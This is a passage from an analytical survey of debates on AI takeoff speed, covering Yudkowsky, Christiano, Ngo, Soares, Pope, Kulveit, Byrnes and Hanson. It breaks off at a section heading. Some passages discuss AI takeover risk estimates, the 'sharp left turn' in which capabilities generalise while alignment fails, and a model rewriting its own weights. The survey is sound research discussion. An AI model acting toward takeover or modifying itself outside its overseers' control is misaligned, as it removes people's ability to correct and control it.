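In September 2021 Yudkowsky wrote a running commentary on *Takeoff Speeds*, which led into his debate with Christiano. He agreed that evolution had not selected for general usefulness in either species, and that progress should look "at least somewhat different" when developers do aim for it. He thought he could already see the difference in GPT-3 and in MuZero, a game-playing program from Google's DeepMind. They covered a wider range of tasks than he would expect of an animal at a similar stage, but did so shallowly.

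His main objection to Christiano's argument is that selection did not favour scientific ability in humans either. It favoured ancestors who could chip handaxes, make water pouches and outwit each other, and people with much the same brains later built nuclear power stations. The lack of selection for science may therefore explain why chimpanzees are bad at it, but not why humans are good at it. To explain that, Christiano needs selection on humans to have started favouring something that also helps with science, such as learning from other people.

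Yudkowsky concludes that minds with very wide abilities lie close to ape minds in the space of possible designs. He reasons that selection had time to add only a limited number of genes, so some fairly small change must be able to make an ape competent in many new fields. This argument doesn't depend on what selection favored, because the change would still be small if wide competence arose as a side effect.

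Here he used his rough figures for chimpanzees, 95 per cent of the human "brain tech" and under 10 per cent of the impact. He thought Christiano was assuming that a design with most of the technology should have a good part of the effect, and he asked for examples, such as a company with 95 per cent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's market value, or a cryptocurrency that came a year before Bitcoin with nearly all of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. These examples are weaker than they look because customers tend to gather around one shop or one currency, so a small advantage can win most of a market even when the products are nearly equal.

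Yudkowsky's broadest complaint was that the post, as he read it, starts from smooth progress as the default, gives reasons why the human case might not apply to AI, and then returns to that default. But the human case is the only time anyone has seen general intelligence arise, and the returns were steep. He accused Christiano of replacing this known curve with an imagined smooth one, and called that asking for "a specific miracle".

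He is right that a difference between evolution and engineering is not in itself evidence that AI will progress smoothly. At most it makes the human case less informative, so Christiano needs other evidence for smooth progress, which he takes from the record of other technologies. In the debate he said he expected AI to develop like computers, aeroplanes or solar panels, while Yudkowsky seemed to expect something like nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky answered that the Wright brothers' first aeroplane would support his view just as well. However, "known" is too strong a word for the human curve, since nobody has a scale on which to draw it.

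### Elephants, birds and dinosaurs

Later in the same exchange, Christiano questioned whether anything special had happened between chimpanzees and humans. He guessed that the main difference was the number of neurons, along with more of the changes already under way in primates. Chimpanzees are already extremely clever for animals, and brains had been growing faster and faster in both primates and birds. He argued that if something exceptional was happening before the split, it probably contributed to what came after, because otherwise there would be "too many coincidences". He thought elephants might have produced a much cleverer species within 100 million years, and dinosaurs within several hundred million, if primates had not done so first.

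Yudkowsky asked why, if bigger brains were enough, the largest animals had not reached human-level intelligence long before humans did. Elephant brains weigh three to four times as much as human ones, and extra brain tissue is a proportionately smaller burden on a large body. He suggested that human ancestors had better algorithms and so gained more from each added neuron. Christiano replied that elephants mostly need big brains to run big bodies. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who took part in the discussion, added that elephants have fewer synapses, or connections between neurons, than humans do. Christiano also pointed to birds, which are clever even though their brains are small and use little energy. Most animals never evolved such brains, though they are evidently possible, so selection can fail to produce a useful trait for a very long time.

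When Cotra pressed him on where the better algorithms came from, Yudkowsky said his view required a major change since the dinosaurs but did not require one in the same way since the split from chimpanzees. He expected that 95 per cent of what set human ancestors apart from dinosaurs was already present in the last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees, though he still expected many later changes to brain circuitry. The disagreement about apes is therefore narrower than it first appears. If most of the important changes came before the split, the last few million years were the end of a long build-up, but the effects on the world could still have been sudden.

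Christiano and Yudkowsky still disagreed widely about the size of the gap between chimpanzees and humans. Christiano estimated that the effect of brain size among living people, extrapolated down to a chimpanzee's brain, would account for most of it, along with modest adaptations for culture. This put a chimpanzee about four standard deviations below the human average, comparable to a person with an IQ of 40. Yudkowsky called this blatantly false. He noted that most people with such low scores have suffered some kind of damage and don't just have a smaller healthy brain, which is a serious problem for the estimate. But he agreed that the answer matters. If the step from ape to human was mostly due to size, he said, that would be "a pretty different world", in which intelligence was less dangerous by default.

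Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about language models in a similar way. Christiano expected the models to improve gradually to human level as developers enlarged them and made small adjustments. Yudkowsky thought GPT-3 lacked a deeper core of general reasoning and would need a major change of architecture to gain it. This disagreement was hard to test. Yudkowsky considered several of the changes on Christiano's list to be large, and Christiano observed that, by this standard, large changes were already happening more than once a year. To test their views, they would have had to agree on how much a change improves a model, rather than on how new it looks.

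### When would AI overtake its developers?

Christiano expected AI to take over AI research when it was about as fast as human researchers, and saw no reason why this should happen only once AI could double its abilities in ten seconds. Likewise, he said, the obvious prediction is that culture overtakes evolution when the two are equally fast. Yudkowsky asked exactly when in hominin history intelligence had been as fast as natural selection, and doubted that anyone could measure this.

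They came closest to agreeing on how to frame the question when they asked how long a given AI, working alone, would need to go through an intelligence explosion. Both accepted that an AI that could do it in two years would come before one that could do it in two hours, but they disagreed about how long before. Christiano guessed that the time needed would halve every year. Going from two years to two hours takes about 13 halvings, or 13 years at that rate, so the slower AI would have finished its explosion long before anyone built the faster one.

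His guess also implies how long the first explosion would last. Let *T* be the time needed today, in years. An AI built after *t* years would finish at:

t + T × 2^(−t)

Building the AI earlier means a slower explosion, but beyond some point waiting adds more time than it saves. The explosion finishes earliest if it starts when the time it takes has fallen to 1/ln 2, or about 1.4 years. A two-hour explosion could happen first only if an explosion would still have taken more than a year just one year beforehand, and that time then collapsed. This is roughly what Yudkowsky expects, because he thinks that below some threshold no explosion happens, however long the AI runs. As Cotra put it, Yudkowsky expects the time needed to drop from infinity to something fairly short, while Christiano expects it to drop to something long and then keep falling.

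### Ngo's two questions

In his critique, Ngo turns the argument into two questions. The first is whether there are simple changes to chimpanzees, or other animals, that would make them much better at accumulating culture. He put the probability that there are at 50 per cent. The second is whether people will continually pursue all the simple but powerful changes to their AI systems, which he gave a probability of 30 per cent.

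In the comments on *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, one commenter replied that of course there were simple changes, and asked, "How else did humans evolve?" This commenter thought the important question was whether people will overlook the equivalent changes in AI. Another tentatively agreed that Ngo had been too quick to treat the question about animals as decisive. The objection seems right, because both sides rely on the simple changes, so their existence cannot settle the disagreement. Yudkowsky cites them to show that wide abilities are close at hand, and Christiano cites them to show that selection had neglected them.

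It matters why other animals never made those changes. Ngo thinks chimpanzees have good general cognitive skills, such as memory, and good social skills, but very poor cultural skills, such as language, imitation and teaching. No animal besides humans has even a simple language, including parrots, which can form words well. He considered three explanations and gave a very rough probability that each was the most important.

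| Why other animals lack advanced cultural skills | Ngo's probability | What it suggests for AI |
|---|---|---|
| The skills are not much use without near-human general and social skills | 40% | A skill may become valuable abruptly once others are in place |
| Selection does not favour the skills directly | 45% | The human leap came from a change in selection, as Christiano argues |
| The skills are too complex to acquire without near-human general and social skills | 15% | Developers may be able to add some skills quickly once others are in place |

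Some work suggests that the value of culture rises steeply as copying becomes more accurate, which lends some support to the idea that culture is of little use to less able animals. Culture may also be more useful in larger social groups. If its value does rise this way, culture would have taken off abruptly even under steady selection for it.

Christiano's explanation depends on culture requiring more than one individual. Speech is useless without a listener, speakers may lie, and listeners may not reciprocate. Selection on individuals could therefore fail to reward early steps that would benefit everyone. Ngo found it plausible that a few thousand years of deliberate breeding could give chimpanzees useful cultural skills. But he noted that many kinds of altruism have overcome the same obstacles, often by starting among relatives, and that chimpanzees do help each other. It is odd that early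 culture never appeared if it would have been even more valuable.

The remaining explanation is hard to judge. Human infants are remarkably good at learning language. This ability may depend on complex machinery that took a long time to evolve, or the structure of language may reflect ways of thinking that apes already had. Ngo assigns a total of 55 per cent to explanations that make abrupt progress in AI more likely, and 45 per cent to the one closest to Christiano's.

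Ngo was more doubtful about the developers. Researchers can neglect a powerful idea for years, as the field of AI did when it largely dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised them in *Perceptrons*. Ngo also suspected that someone studying chimpanzees, with no example of culture to look at, would not have predicted how much chimpanzees stood to gain from it. AI researchers have the example of humans, but it has not taught them much about how human intelligence works.

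The longer an idea is neglected, the more it might improve ability once researchers use it, because computing power keeps growing. Suppose ability rises with the square root of computing power, and a new insight makes it rise with the power 0.6 instead. The insight multiplies ability by four with a million units of computing power, and by ten with ten billion. Ngo guessed that AI had moved into a period of this kind, in which insights mainly help researchers make better use of hardware. If insights and hardware were substitutes instead, steady growth in hardware would smooth out the jumps.

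Even developers who know what they want may be unable to get it from training. Gradient descent lowers a loss, which is not the same as making a model useful. GPT-3's developers trained it to predict text and hoped that wider skills would follow. If developers often train on what is easy to measure and hope that the results carry over, then AI training is much like natural selection, in that one quantity improves steadily while the ability they care about could improve suddenly.

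Christiano had already conceded that individual training runs often behave this way, but not that the AI field as a whole does. Developers test trained systems and keep only what people find useful, which pushes the field towards usefulness even when no single training loss does. People can also do whatever an AI does badly, so an incomplete system can be valuable in a way that an incomplete animal cannot. Ngo also mentions this point. But developers can only select for abilities they notice and test, and he expected the mismatch to grow as AI systems generalise more widely.

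He judged Christiano's argument plausible but "far from fully convincing", and moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff. He also believed the dispute mattered less than its participants thought, because both men were predicting a fast takeoff by most other people's standards.

### Smooth progress can still be very fast

In the 2021 debate, Christiano suggested that AI output might double about once a year until AI took over its own development, then double in six months, then in three, and so on. If each doubling took half as long as the one before, all the doublings from the six-month one onward would fit into a single year.

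So a defender of smooth progress can give very urgent warnings without contradiction. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Christiano spoke of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field 2026, *'Sock puppets'*, Forbes Australia). By a takeover he meant that AI systems would be in charge and people would be about as able to stop them as a private citizen is to stop the US military. According to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, he put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. On a podcast the same month, he gave about one chance in three of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down, and put the risk of a takeover in that year nearer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

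These forecasts of when AI will become dangerous fit either a smooth or an abrupt rise in ability. But Christiano said in Toronto that the previous three to six months had brought roughly what one might expect shortly before something very bad. That sounds more like his old view, in which warning signs come first, than like a jump without warning.

The forecasts are harder to reconcile with Christiano's economic test. If superintelligence arrived in 2027 and soon caused world output to double within a year, the earlier four-year doubling that a slow takeoff requires would not have had time to happen. The takeoff could still count as slow if the economy took several more years to respond.

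In 2021, Christiano had named some developments that would suggest Yudkowsky was right, including a giant project in which a company like Google automated its own work with little effect on the wider economy. On the 2026 podcast, he argued that an AI trained entirely inside a data centre could still be too capable for people to compete with or control. An intelligence explosion of that kind might look perfectly smooth to the engineers measuring it, and it might barely show in the rest of the economy until it was nearly over.

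## Whether a learner can outrun the process that built it

Christiano and Yudkowsky argued mainly about which abilities selection had favoured. Soares starts after selection had built a human brain, when people began to gain abilities in a different way. In 2022 he coined the term "sharp left turn" for a point at which an AI's abilities suddenly generalise far beyond its training while its alignment does not. In *A central AI alignment problem*, he guesses that some team will eventually have an AI that can master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the whole world more or less by itself. He thinks it would probably need no training in its most impressive skills, just as humans reached the Moon without selection ever having to favour good rocket engineers.

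His evidence is that humans sharply accelerated several trends in what animals can do. With machines, people now fly far faster and higher than any other animal and carry far more weight. They did this without recursive self-improvement, in which a mind redesigns itself, since humans still can't redesign their own brains.

In a follow-up post, Soares applies the same idea to AI training. Much of what modern people can do comes from their culture and textbooks, not their genomes. Similarly, he expects many of an AI's gains to come from sources other than gradient descent, so engineers who tracked only what each round of training added could miss most of the improvement.

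Soares expects AI to develop general reasoning because very different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, much as the same arithmetic applies to apples and to money. A learner that practises enough of these tasks should move towards general reasoning, even if the process that built it has no foresight. This is a reason to expect such reasoning eventually, but it doesn't show how quickly an AI that had it would improve. Soares relies on the human case for the speed. His claim that alignment would fail at the same moment is part of the separate argument about goals.

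### The learning that death destroyed

The best-known reply, *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023), accepts that humans made a sharp left turn but argues that AI training lacks the conditions for one. It won first prize in an essay contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, points out that what an animal learns over its life is lost when it dies. Its offspring inherit its genes and start learning from the beginning, so however much the animals learn, the species improves only as fast as selection changes its genes. But humans pass some of their knowledge to their children, who can build on it.

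Pope estimates how much difference this makes. He assumes that a brain updates itself twice a second and that a generation lasts 20 years, or about 630 million seconds:

2 × 630 million ≈ 1.26 billion updates per generation

Natural selection makes one update per generation. If only one part in 10,000 of what people learn becomes a lasting part of culture, culture still gains the equivalent of 126,000 updates in the same period. Pope therefore estimates that culture advances at about 100,000 times the speed of genetic evolution. On his account, the brains of human ancestors had been improving smoothly, but this mattered little until culture let their learning accumulate.

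The calculation shows how much learning might have been wasted, but it is a poor estimate of how fast culture developed. It treats a change in one brain as equal to a change in the genes of a whole population, although Pope thinks the brain's update is probably better. Taken literally, it implies that culture could match six million years of genetic evolution in 60 years. *Homo sapiens* has existed for roughly 300,000 years and spent nearly all of them without farming. For most of that time, either far less than one part in 10,000 of what people learned lasted, or people lost old knowledge almost as fast as they gained new knowledge.

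Pope's figure also assumes that whatever enters culture stays there. Suppose instead that each generation adds 126,000 updates and loses a share *d* of everything already in the culture. The total then levels off at:

126,000 ÷ d

If each generation loses one per cent, culture stops growing at 12.6 million updates, a hundredth of what one person learns in 20 years, but with no loss it grows indefinitely. So a species can pass on a lot of knowledge and still make no lasting progress, and retaining knowledge modestly better can raise the limit enormously. Pope attributes the human leap to a change in how knowledge was passed on, but that change could itself have involved a threshold.

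### Does AI training waste as much?

Pope then asks whether AI has a similar overhang, meaning a stock of unused resources or ability that one missing piece would release all at once. To copy evolution, developers would have to train a great many small models for billions of steps each, delete them all, make one slight change to the design and begin again. They don't do this because it would be a terrible use of computing power. Instead, they put most of it into one large training run, where the learning from every step stays in the model.

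Pope cites OpenAI's report on GPT-4. Extensive tuning was not feasible for such a large model, so its developers developed methods to predict some of its performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing power. Pope doubts that all the tuning used as much computing power as the final run. By his count, the inner process in evolution took about a billion steps for each step of the outer one.

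Developers train each new model from scratch, which seems to discard what the old one learned, much as an animal's death does. Pope answers that each leading model uses several times as much computing power as the last, so the old models don't contain much worth saving. He gives no figure, but we can calculate one. If every model uses *k* times as much computing power as the one before, all the earlier models together used 1/(k − 1) as much as the newest. If *k* is 10, reusing all of that work perfectly would add 11 per cent to the newest model's total. If *k* is 2, it would double the total, which is far less than a factor of 100,000.

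He concludes that once we understand what caused the human leap and find that AI development lacks that cause, we should ignore the human case when forecasting AI. He gives the analogy of a company that wants to build reliable cars. Somebody warns that its cars may explode as they get more powerful, because cars from an earlier maker, EVO-Inc., sometimes did. But "insane space clowns" ran EVO-Inc. and used landmines as hubcaps. The new company still has to design safe fuel tanks, but it can't learn how from EVO-Inc. If it applied the lessons of EVO-Inc.'s crashes, it might put armour between the driver and the wheels and leave the fuel tank as dangerous as before.

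Pope does not rule out a fast takeoff. AIs might do AI research themselves, and progress might speed up sharply around the time they contribute more than people do. They might also collect their own training data, for instance by running biology experiments much faster than human scientists can. He expects either to produce a smaller jump than culture did, because neither would suddenly introduce a learning process many orders of magnitude faster than anything before it. He also expects the gains to be less general, since an AI would improve mainly in the fields where it had new data. Developers can already experiment with early versions of both, which should make the change easier to manage.

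### Does an explained case still count as evidence?

The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, objected that an event still counts as evidence after it has been explained. He argued that if forecasters ignored every past case whose mechanism they understood and could not find in the new case, they would have almost no past cases left to use. He suggested imagining that civilisation had developed slowly and steadily over millions of years. People would then surely have had less reason to expect a leap from AI, so the fast development that actually happened must make a leap seem at least somewhat more likely.

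That reasoning is valid as long as the slow history was a real possibility. In the comments, Pope answered that such a history was close to impossible. If selection builds fast learners whose knowledge is lost when they die, he expects a leap as soon as they can pass on enough of it, whether or not intelligence tends to advance in leaps elsewhere. In the earlier calculation for Christiano's argument, *q* was the probability of a human-like leap if intelligence is not jumpy. Pope is in effect saying that *q* is nearly 1, so dividing the old odds by *q* barely changes them.

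It would be hard to be that sure. Suppose someone is 80 per cent confident in Pope's explanation, and thinks that if it is wrong, a leap would have had only one chance in ten without jumpiness. Then:

q = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.82

Someone who started with a 20 per cent probability of a sudden jump in AI should now be at 23 per cent. If they have only 50 per cent confidence in Pope's explanation, they should be at 31 per cent. So Mowshowitz is right that the human case is still some evidence for a jump, but it is weak evidence if Pope's explanation is probably correct.

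Pope also argued that human evolution and AI development can share a cause and still behave very differently. In both, a stronger optimiser that runs for more steps makes more progress. In AI development, computing power grows along a trend, so this rule predicts that the trend will continue. In human evolution, he said, culture suddenly put about a billion times as much optimisation to use, so the same rule predicts a leap. The billion figure includes everything a brain learns, but by the figures in his essay, only one part in 10,000 of that would have lasted.

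Mowshowitz accepted that if the human leap was bound to happen, people should discuss the mechanisms behind it instead of citing the leap itself. He thought they cite it because most people would not find those mechanisms obvious without the example.

But he thought the mechanisms in AI were closer to the human case than Pope did. He compared AIs that help with AI research to people who work out how to teach others, and AIs that look for better training data to parents who prepare lessons for their children. He asked why the speed-up should be so much smaller this time if many copies of a human-level researcher could work in parallel at machine speed. He also saw no reason why the inner process would need a billion times the resources of the outer one, since it only has to be better at the task that matters.

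Some of this disagreement is about words. Mowshowitz would call a takeoff of a few years sharp enough, whereas Pope allows for a fast takeoff and reserves "sharp left turn" for a sudden gain in generality that also breaks alignment. Mowshowitz's more important argument is that humans got past a series of bottlenecks, each time using their latest abilities to overcome the next one. Pope examined one bottleneck and argued that AI doesn't have it. Other bottlenecks could still be holding AI back unnoticed, but the human case would give us little help in finding them.

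### Other animals also pass on what they learn

Pope's argument is conditional on our understanding the human leap. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, denies that we do in *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* (2023). He notes that many animals pass on more than their genes. Young animals imitate their parents, inherit useful microbes from them and grow up in surroundings that earlier generations have changed, such as the pond behind a beaver dam. Monkeys also have mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it watches another perform it. Kulveit reports that about 10 per cent of the neurons in two regions of the monkey cortex behave this way, and infers that monkeys could copy a great deal from their parents.

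If animals could pass on knowledge long before humans existed, culture alone does not explain why the leap came when it did. It would also be odd for so many species to have some way of getting such a large benefit and not use it. Kulveit thinks animals probably passed on about as much knowledge as was worth passing on, until something else changed and made learning from others more valuable.

Pope replied that these channels are already full. Each generation of animals receives about the same amount through them, so its advantage over what genes alone would provide stays fixed, while in humans the total keeps rising. This reply is reasonable, and the calculation above shows how such a plateau can arise, since knowledge stops accumulating once losses match gains. However, it doesn't explain what changed in humans.

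Kulveit doubted that capacity was the limit, because mirror neurons could probably carry far more than animals learn in their lives. He suggested that language worked more like a software upgrade, as when people attached modems to both ends of a telephone line and sent much more information than a voice call does, without changing the wire. On this view, culture is a second evolutionary process as well as extra data for the next generation. Ideas spread between brains, and the process took off when each idea began to produce more than one copy of itself on average.

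Kulveit illustrates this with a fantasy world in which an ancestor who repeats exactly the right string of 128 bits can cast a spell that raises fitness by 50 per cent. Everyone has enough memory to learn the string and teach it to their children, so abilities leap once someone finds it. He argues that nobody knows enough to rule out that human history was like this, though he doesn't claim it was, and that if such a thing can happen with AI, a discontinuity is more likely.

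This is a stronger reason to doubt Pope's explanation than to doubt his comparison with AI. Whatever set off the human leap, the leap could still have been large because fast learning had previously gone to waste. A similar trigger in AI would have a much smaller effect if AI wasted much less of its learning. But Kulveit also doubts that AI wastes so little. He points out that if you explain something new to GPT-4 and then open a new conversation, it won't retain what you told it, whereas a person would.

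### Learning that continues after training

This kind of forgetting is central to *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (Byrnes, 2025), a review of the whole dispute. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who also works on neuroscience, agrees with Pope that natural selection is too unlike AI training to be a good guide to it. He instead uses a story in which a demigod called Ev designs human beings 100,000 years ago, sets them going and comes back today. Their brains are just as she left them, but people have gone from stone tools to nuclear weapons without outside help. Ev stands for the programmers, and what people learn during their lives stands for AI training.

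The story keeps the leap without natural selection, so the objection that natural selection designed wastefully doesn't apply to it. It still includes mortal people who pass on knowledge, as Pope's account requires. Byrnes argues that these people also judge which ideas are right and build further ideas on the ones that survive. He thinks language models already resemble humans in how much information they can share, but in January 2025 he thought publicly available models could do hardly any lasting selection and accumulation of ideas on their own.

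His example is a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody gave them new data. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero similarly improved at board games by playing against itself, which worked because the rules always determine who has won. In mathematics, a program called a proof assistant can check every step of a formal proof. Law and military strategy have no such program, so people have to judge for themselves whether an idea makes sense, and they get better at this with practice.

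In the discussion under his essay, Pope said that a system can teach itself wherever it is better at recognising good answers than at producing them. It can write many answers, score them, train on the best ones and repeat. He added in another exchange that in most fields the scores eventually stop matching real quality, and the gains end. Byrnes accepts the method but thinks Pope underrates how far judgement can improve along the way. How far a system can teach itself probably differs between fields, and an AI that taught itself without limit in mathematics might still get stuck in politics.

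Byrnes distinguished this kind of learning from AI doing AI research. He compared an AI that designs its own successor to an early human who breeds cleverer children, which isn't how people got from stone tools to nuclear weapons. An AI that kept learning by itself would improve in the same way people did. This adds a third route to the two Pope allowed for. Byrnes expected the transition to be more gradual than one training run, perhaps taking a couple of years.

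One participant in the discussion under Pope's essay saw no reason to expect jumps from continued learning. The participant argued that the lack of it was just one of many inefficiencies in AI training, and that developers who still had plenty of good text would gain more by training on that. Byrnes replied by comparing two ways to spend a week trying to invent an experiment. One was to read randomly chosen AI papers at exactly one second per word, and the other was to think, reread and follow whatever seemed promising. He thought the second was obviously far better. The participant agreed that it was better for a person, but did not think current AI systems learned well enough for it to be better for them.

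Another commenter described how slow experiments could hold back even a brilliant learner. Suppose an AI takes an hour to design an experiment that has a 75 per cent chance of success, while a person takes a week and has a 50 per cent chance. If the experiment itself takes three weeks, the AI produces only twice as many successes in the same time. It could do better by running many experiments at once, but only if it had enough computers or laboratories.

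A commenter also suggested that the jump could be larger, because AI has a "culture overhang": its training data already contain much of what humanity has written. An AI that became good enough at scientific reasoning to tell sound work from poor work, and to combine what it had read, might suddenly get far more out of the same text. Early humans had no such body of writing to learn from. Pope's calculation leaves out this possibility because it counts wasted learning steps, not knowledge that is available to a learner but that it can't yet use.

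### Models that reason, remember and edit themselves

Developers now train many models to reason at length before they answer, and reward them when the answer is correct. This is closer to natural selection than the training Pope had in mind, in that the model does much more reasoning between adjustments to the model's parameters. If a model writes 10,000 words in each of 1,000 attempts at some problems before the training program makes one adjustment, it produces ten million words of reasoning per adjustment. Pope thought it implausible that developers would give an inner process even several orders of magnitude more resources than the outer one.

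But unlike an animal's experience, which is lost when it dies, some of this reasoning can be kept, because AI training can make the model more likely to repeat the steps that appeared in its successful attempts. The next attempt then starts from the improved model. The parallel with death applies after release. A model may spend hours on a hard problem for a user, but whatever it worked out disappears when the conversation ends unless somebody saves the result.

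Some systems get around this by saving notes to a file or database and reading them later. That is perhaps the closest AI comes to human culture, since the knowledge is stored outside the learner and others can use it. AI systems also add to human culture directly. Byrnes wrote in January 2025 that AI had not yet proved any long-standing mathematical conjecture by itself. AI has since proved several, and later models can learn from the published proofs.

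Notes are more limited than human learning because a model can use them only by reading them into its context window, the text it can take into account at one time, and this doesn't change its parameters. Byrnes thinks reading notes is far weaker than real learning. He doubts you could show a person anything that would give them a deep understanding of chemistry in ten minutes, and adding more copies of the same person wouldn't help.

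In November 2026, Jiajun Fan and colleagues had a language model with 27 billion parameters change those parameters, which are also called weights. *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights* (Faisal, 2026) describes how they gave the model access to its weights, its graded answers to maths problems and the means to run itself. The model compared its finished answers with those that had run out of space, found a pattern of internal activity that separated them, and weakened that pattern. Its accuracy on 490 problems it had never seen rose by 6.6 percentage points, or about 32 problems. A second, independent editing session also produced a significant improvement.

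Downes (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, thought people might see the paper as a major turning point, and noted that larger models were better at repairing themselves. The paper does show that a model can make a lasting improvement to itself without gradient descent, which is the kind of gain Soares had in mind. But the edit Faisal describes helped the model finish its answers, and did not obviously teach it any new mathematics. The model also needed graded answers, so it still relied on an outside judge. In Byrnes's terms, it could keep an improvement, but the experiment doesn't show that it could determine on its own what counted as one.

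We can apply Pope's test to these developments by asking how much learning today's systems throw away. Suppose a released model uses as much computing power to answer questions over its lifetime as it used in training. If it learned as much per unit of computing as it did in training, and kept all of it, its total learning would double. If it used ten times as much computing to answer questions as it did in training, the total would be eleven times as large. That would be a big gain, and it could come quickly if one method made it possible, but it is far below the factor of 100,000 that Pope calculated for culture.

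This comparison could understate the effect, because copies of a model might be able to pool their experience in a way people can't. A million copies that each worked for a month would have more than 80,000 years of experience between them. But many would learn the same things, and developers would need a way to combine the changes without damaging what the model already knew.

Forgetting is a problem even for a single copy. Google Research's *The sleep framework* presents a way for language models to retain knowledge in continual learning, where a model keeps learning new things over time. The earlier calculation about culture applies here too. If a model loses one per cent of its added knowledge with every new task, that knowledge will level off after a few hundred tasks, at about a hundred times what the model learns from one. If developers cut the loss to a hundredth of that, the limit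 becomes a hundred times as high. The model would keep improving long after the older one had stopped, but it would not suddenly learn faster when they made the change.

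## Hanson's case for an economy-wide speed-up

Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's opponent in the 2008 debate, argues from the growth of the whole economy, whereas Soares and Pope disagree about what a learner can do once it no longer depends on the process that built it. In Hanson's reading of history, growth has been steady for very long periods and has sped up about four times, with little warning. These speed-ups came with animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about two million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. Hanson thinks another speed-up is plausible and that AI is its most likely cause. But he expects a large part of the world to speed up together, and thinks it very unlikely that one AI system would leap past everyone else.

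### Growth modes

A growth mode is a long period in which the economy, or a stand-in for it in earlier times, doubles at a steady rate. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) looked for such modes in estimates of world product, the total value of what people produce. The simplest version of his model adds several kinds of production, each growing at its own constant rate. For example, an old economy of size 1,000 might double every 900 years, while a new kind of production of size 1 doubles every 15 years.

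| Years later | Old part | New part | Yearly growth of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.08% |
| 75 | 1,059 | 32 | 0.21% |
| 150 | 1,122 | 1,024 | 2.3% |
| 225 | 1,189 | 32,768 | 4.6% |

The new part grows at the same rate throughout, but it barely affects the total for the first 75 years. Someone who knew where to look could have found the new mode much earlier.

A good fit to the historical estimates needed four such terms, with doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years. Hanson found the 58-year term hard to interpret, because it seemed only to smooth the change from farming to industry. He preferred a formula in which a change can be sudden or gradual:

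total = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here *x* is the old mode and *y* the new one. If *a* is 1, this is ordinary addition. If *a* is large, the total follows the larger mode, so the switch is abrupt. If *a* is close to zero, the two modes complement each other and the change is slow. Hanson needed only three terms in this version, which he placed after an earlier mode, the growth of animal brains.

| Mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode |
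|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 152 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144 times |

The world economy actually takes about 15 years to double. In the model, this is because the shift to industry is still under way, and industry becomes the larger part of the economy only in 2020.

### From past speed-ups to the next one

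Hanson then assumes that the next speed-up will be about as large as one of the last three. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years, or about 2,300 days, by the sizes of those speed-ups (246, 152 and 144) gives new doubling times of 9, 15 and 16 days. He called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate". An economy that doubled every two weeks would become 67 million times as large in a year. Using the actual doubling time of 15 years instead of 6.3 gives new doubling times of about three to five and a half weeks.

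The precision comes largely from the choice of formula. The sum of four terms fits almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 per cent against 1.7, but extrapolating from its speed-ups gives a next doubling time anywhere from about three weeks to four years. The two formulas differ mainly in whether they count the change from farming to industry as one large speed-up or two smaller ones.

The method has one success. Dividing farming's doubling time of 909 years by each of the two earlier speed-ups would have predicted an industrial doubling time of four to six years. That is close to the fitted 6.3 years, though well below the 15 years the economy actually takes to double.

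Hanson's dates are much less certain. If the industrial mode multiplied output as much as hunting or farming did, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. If it lasts for as many doublings as the growth of animal brains did, the date is 2072, and another way of counting gives dates up to 2120. Hanson also tested both formulas using only data up to 1900. The sum of four terms predicted that output would grow 35-fold over the twentieth century, and it grew 37-fold. His preferred formula predicted only 22-fold growth, mainly because it placed the takeover by industry 40 years later.

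The value of *a* also determines how much warning people would get. Past transitions provide only two fitted values, 2.4 for farming and 0.094 for industry. With farming's value, growth goes from a tenth to nine tenths of the way between the old rate and the new one in fewer than three doublings of the new mode. With industry's value, this takes about 67 doublings. If the next mode doubled every 2.3 weeks, the change would take six weeks with farming's value and three years with industry's.

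### How little data there is

Only two of the series' 54 data points are from before 10,000 BC. They are estimates of about 10,000 people two million years ago and half a million in 750,000 BC. These two estimates alone imply a doubling time of about 221,000 years, so they could be nearly all the evidence for the hunting mode's doubling time. If there had been 100,000 people two million years ago, the doubling time would be about 540,000 years, and the range for the next mode's doubling time would widen to between four days and five weeks. According to AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, Hanson himself has complained about population estimates for this period.

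For most of the series, "world product" is also close to a count of people, because the economic historian Brad De Long inferred output from population, on the grounds that most people lived near subsistence. Hanson instead derived the figure for animal brains by combining fossil trends in the size of the largest animals and in brain size relative to the body, and he acknowledges that this is not obviously growth in production.

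*Does economic history point toward a singularity* discusses a hypothesis that explains the same history without modes: until the twentieth century, the growth rate was roughly proportional to the level of output. Each doubling would then have taken half as long as the one before, and growth would have accelerated continuously instead of jumping a few times. When Hanson fitted a curve of this kind, its average error was 10 per cent and it reached infinity in 2004. If the hypothesis is right, there are no past jumps from which to predict the next, but supporters of the hypothesis have to explain why growth stopped accelerating.

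In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson checks his account against archaeology. He predicts that growth accelerated smoothly from about 100,000 years ago until farming was near full speed about 5,000 years ago, with no separate revolution in human behaviour 50,000 years ago. He cites early stone-tipped spears and a settlement in Jordan from 20,000 years ago as support. However, his paper had fitted a sharp transition, in which farming raised the growth rate by only about 2 per cent in 10,000 BC and by practically nothing before then. A slow build-up would therefore support his general account but count against that fit.

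### Which past cases resemble AI?

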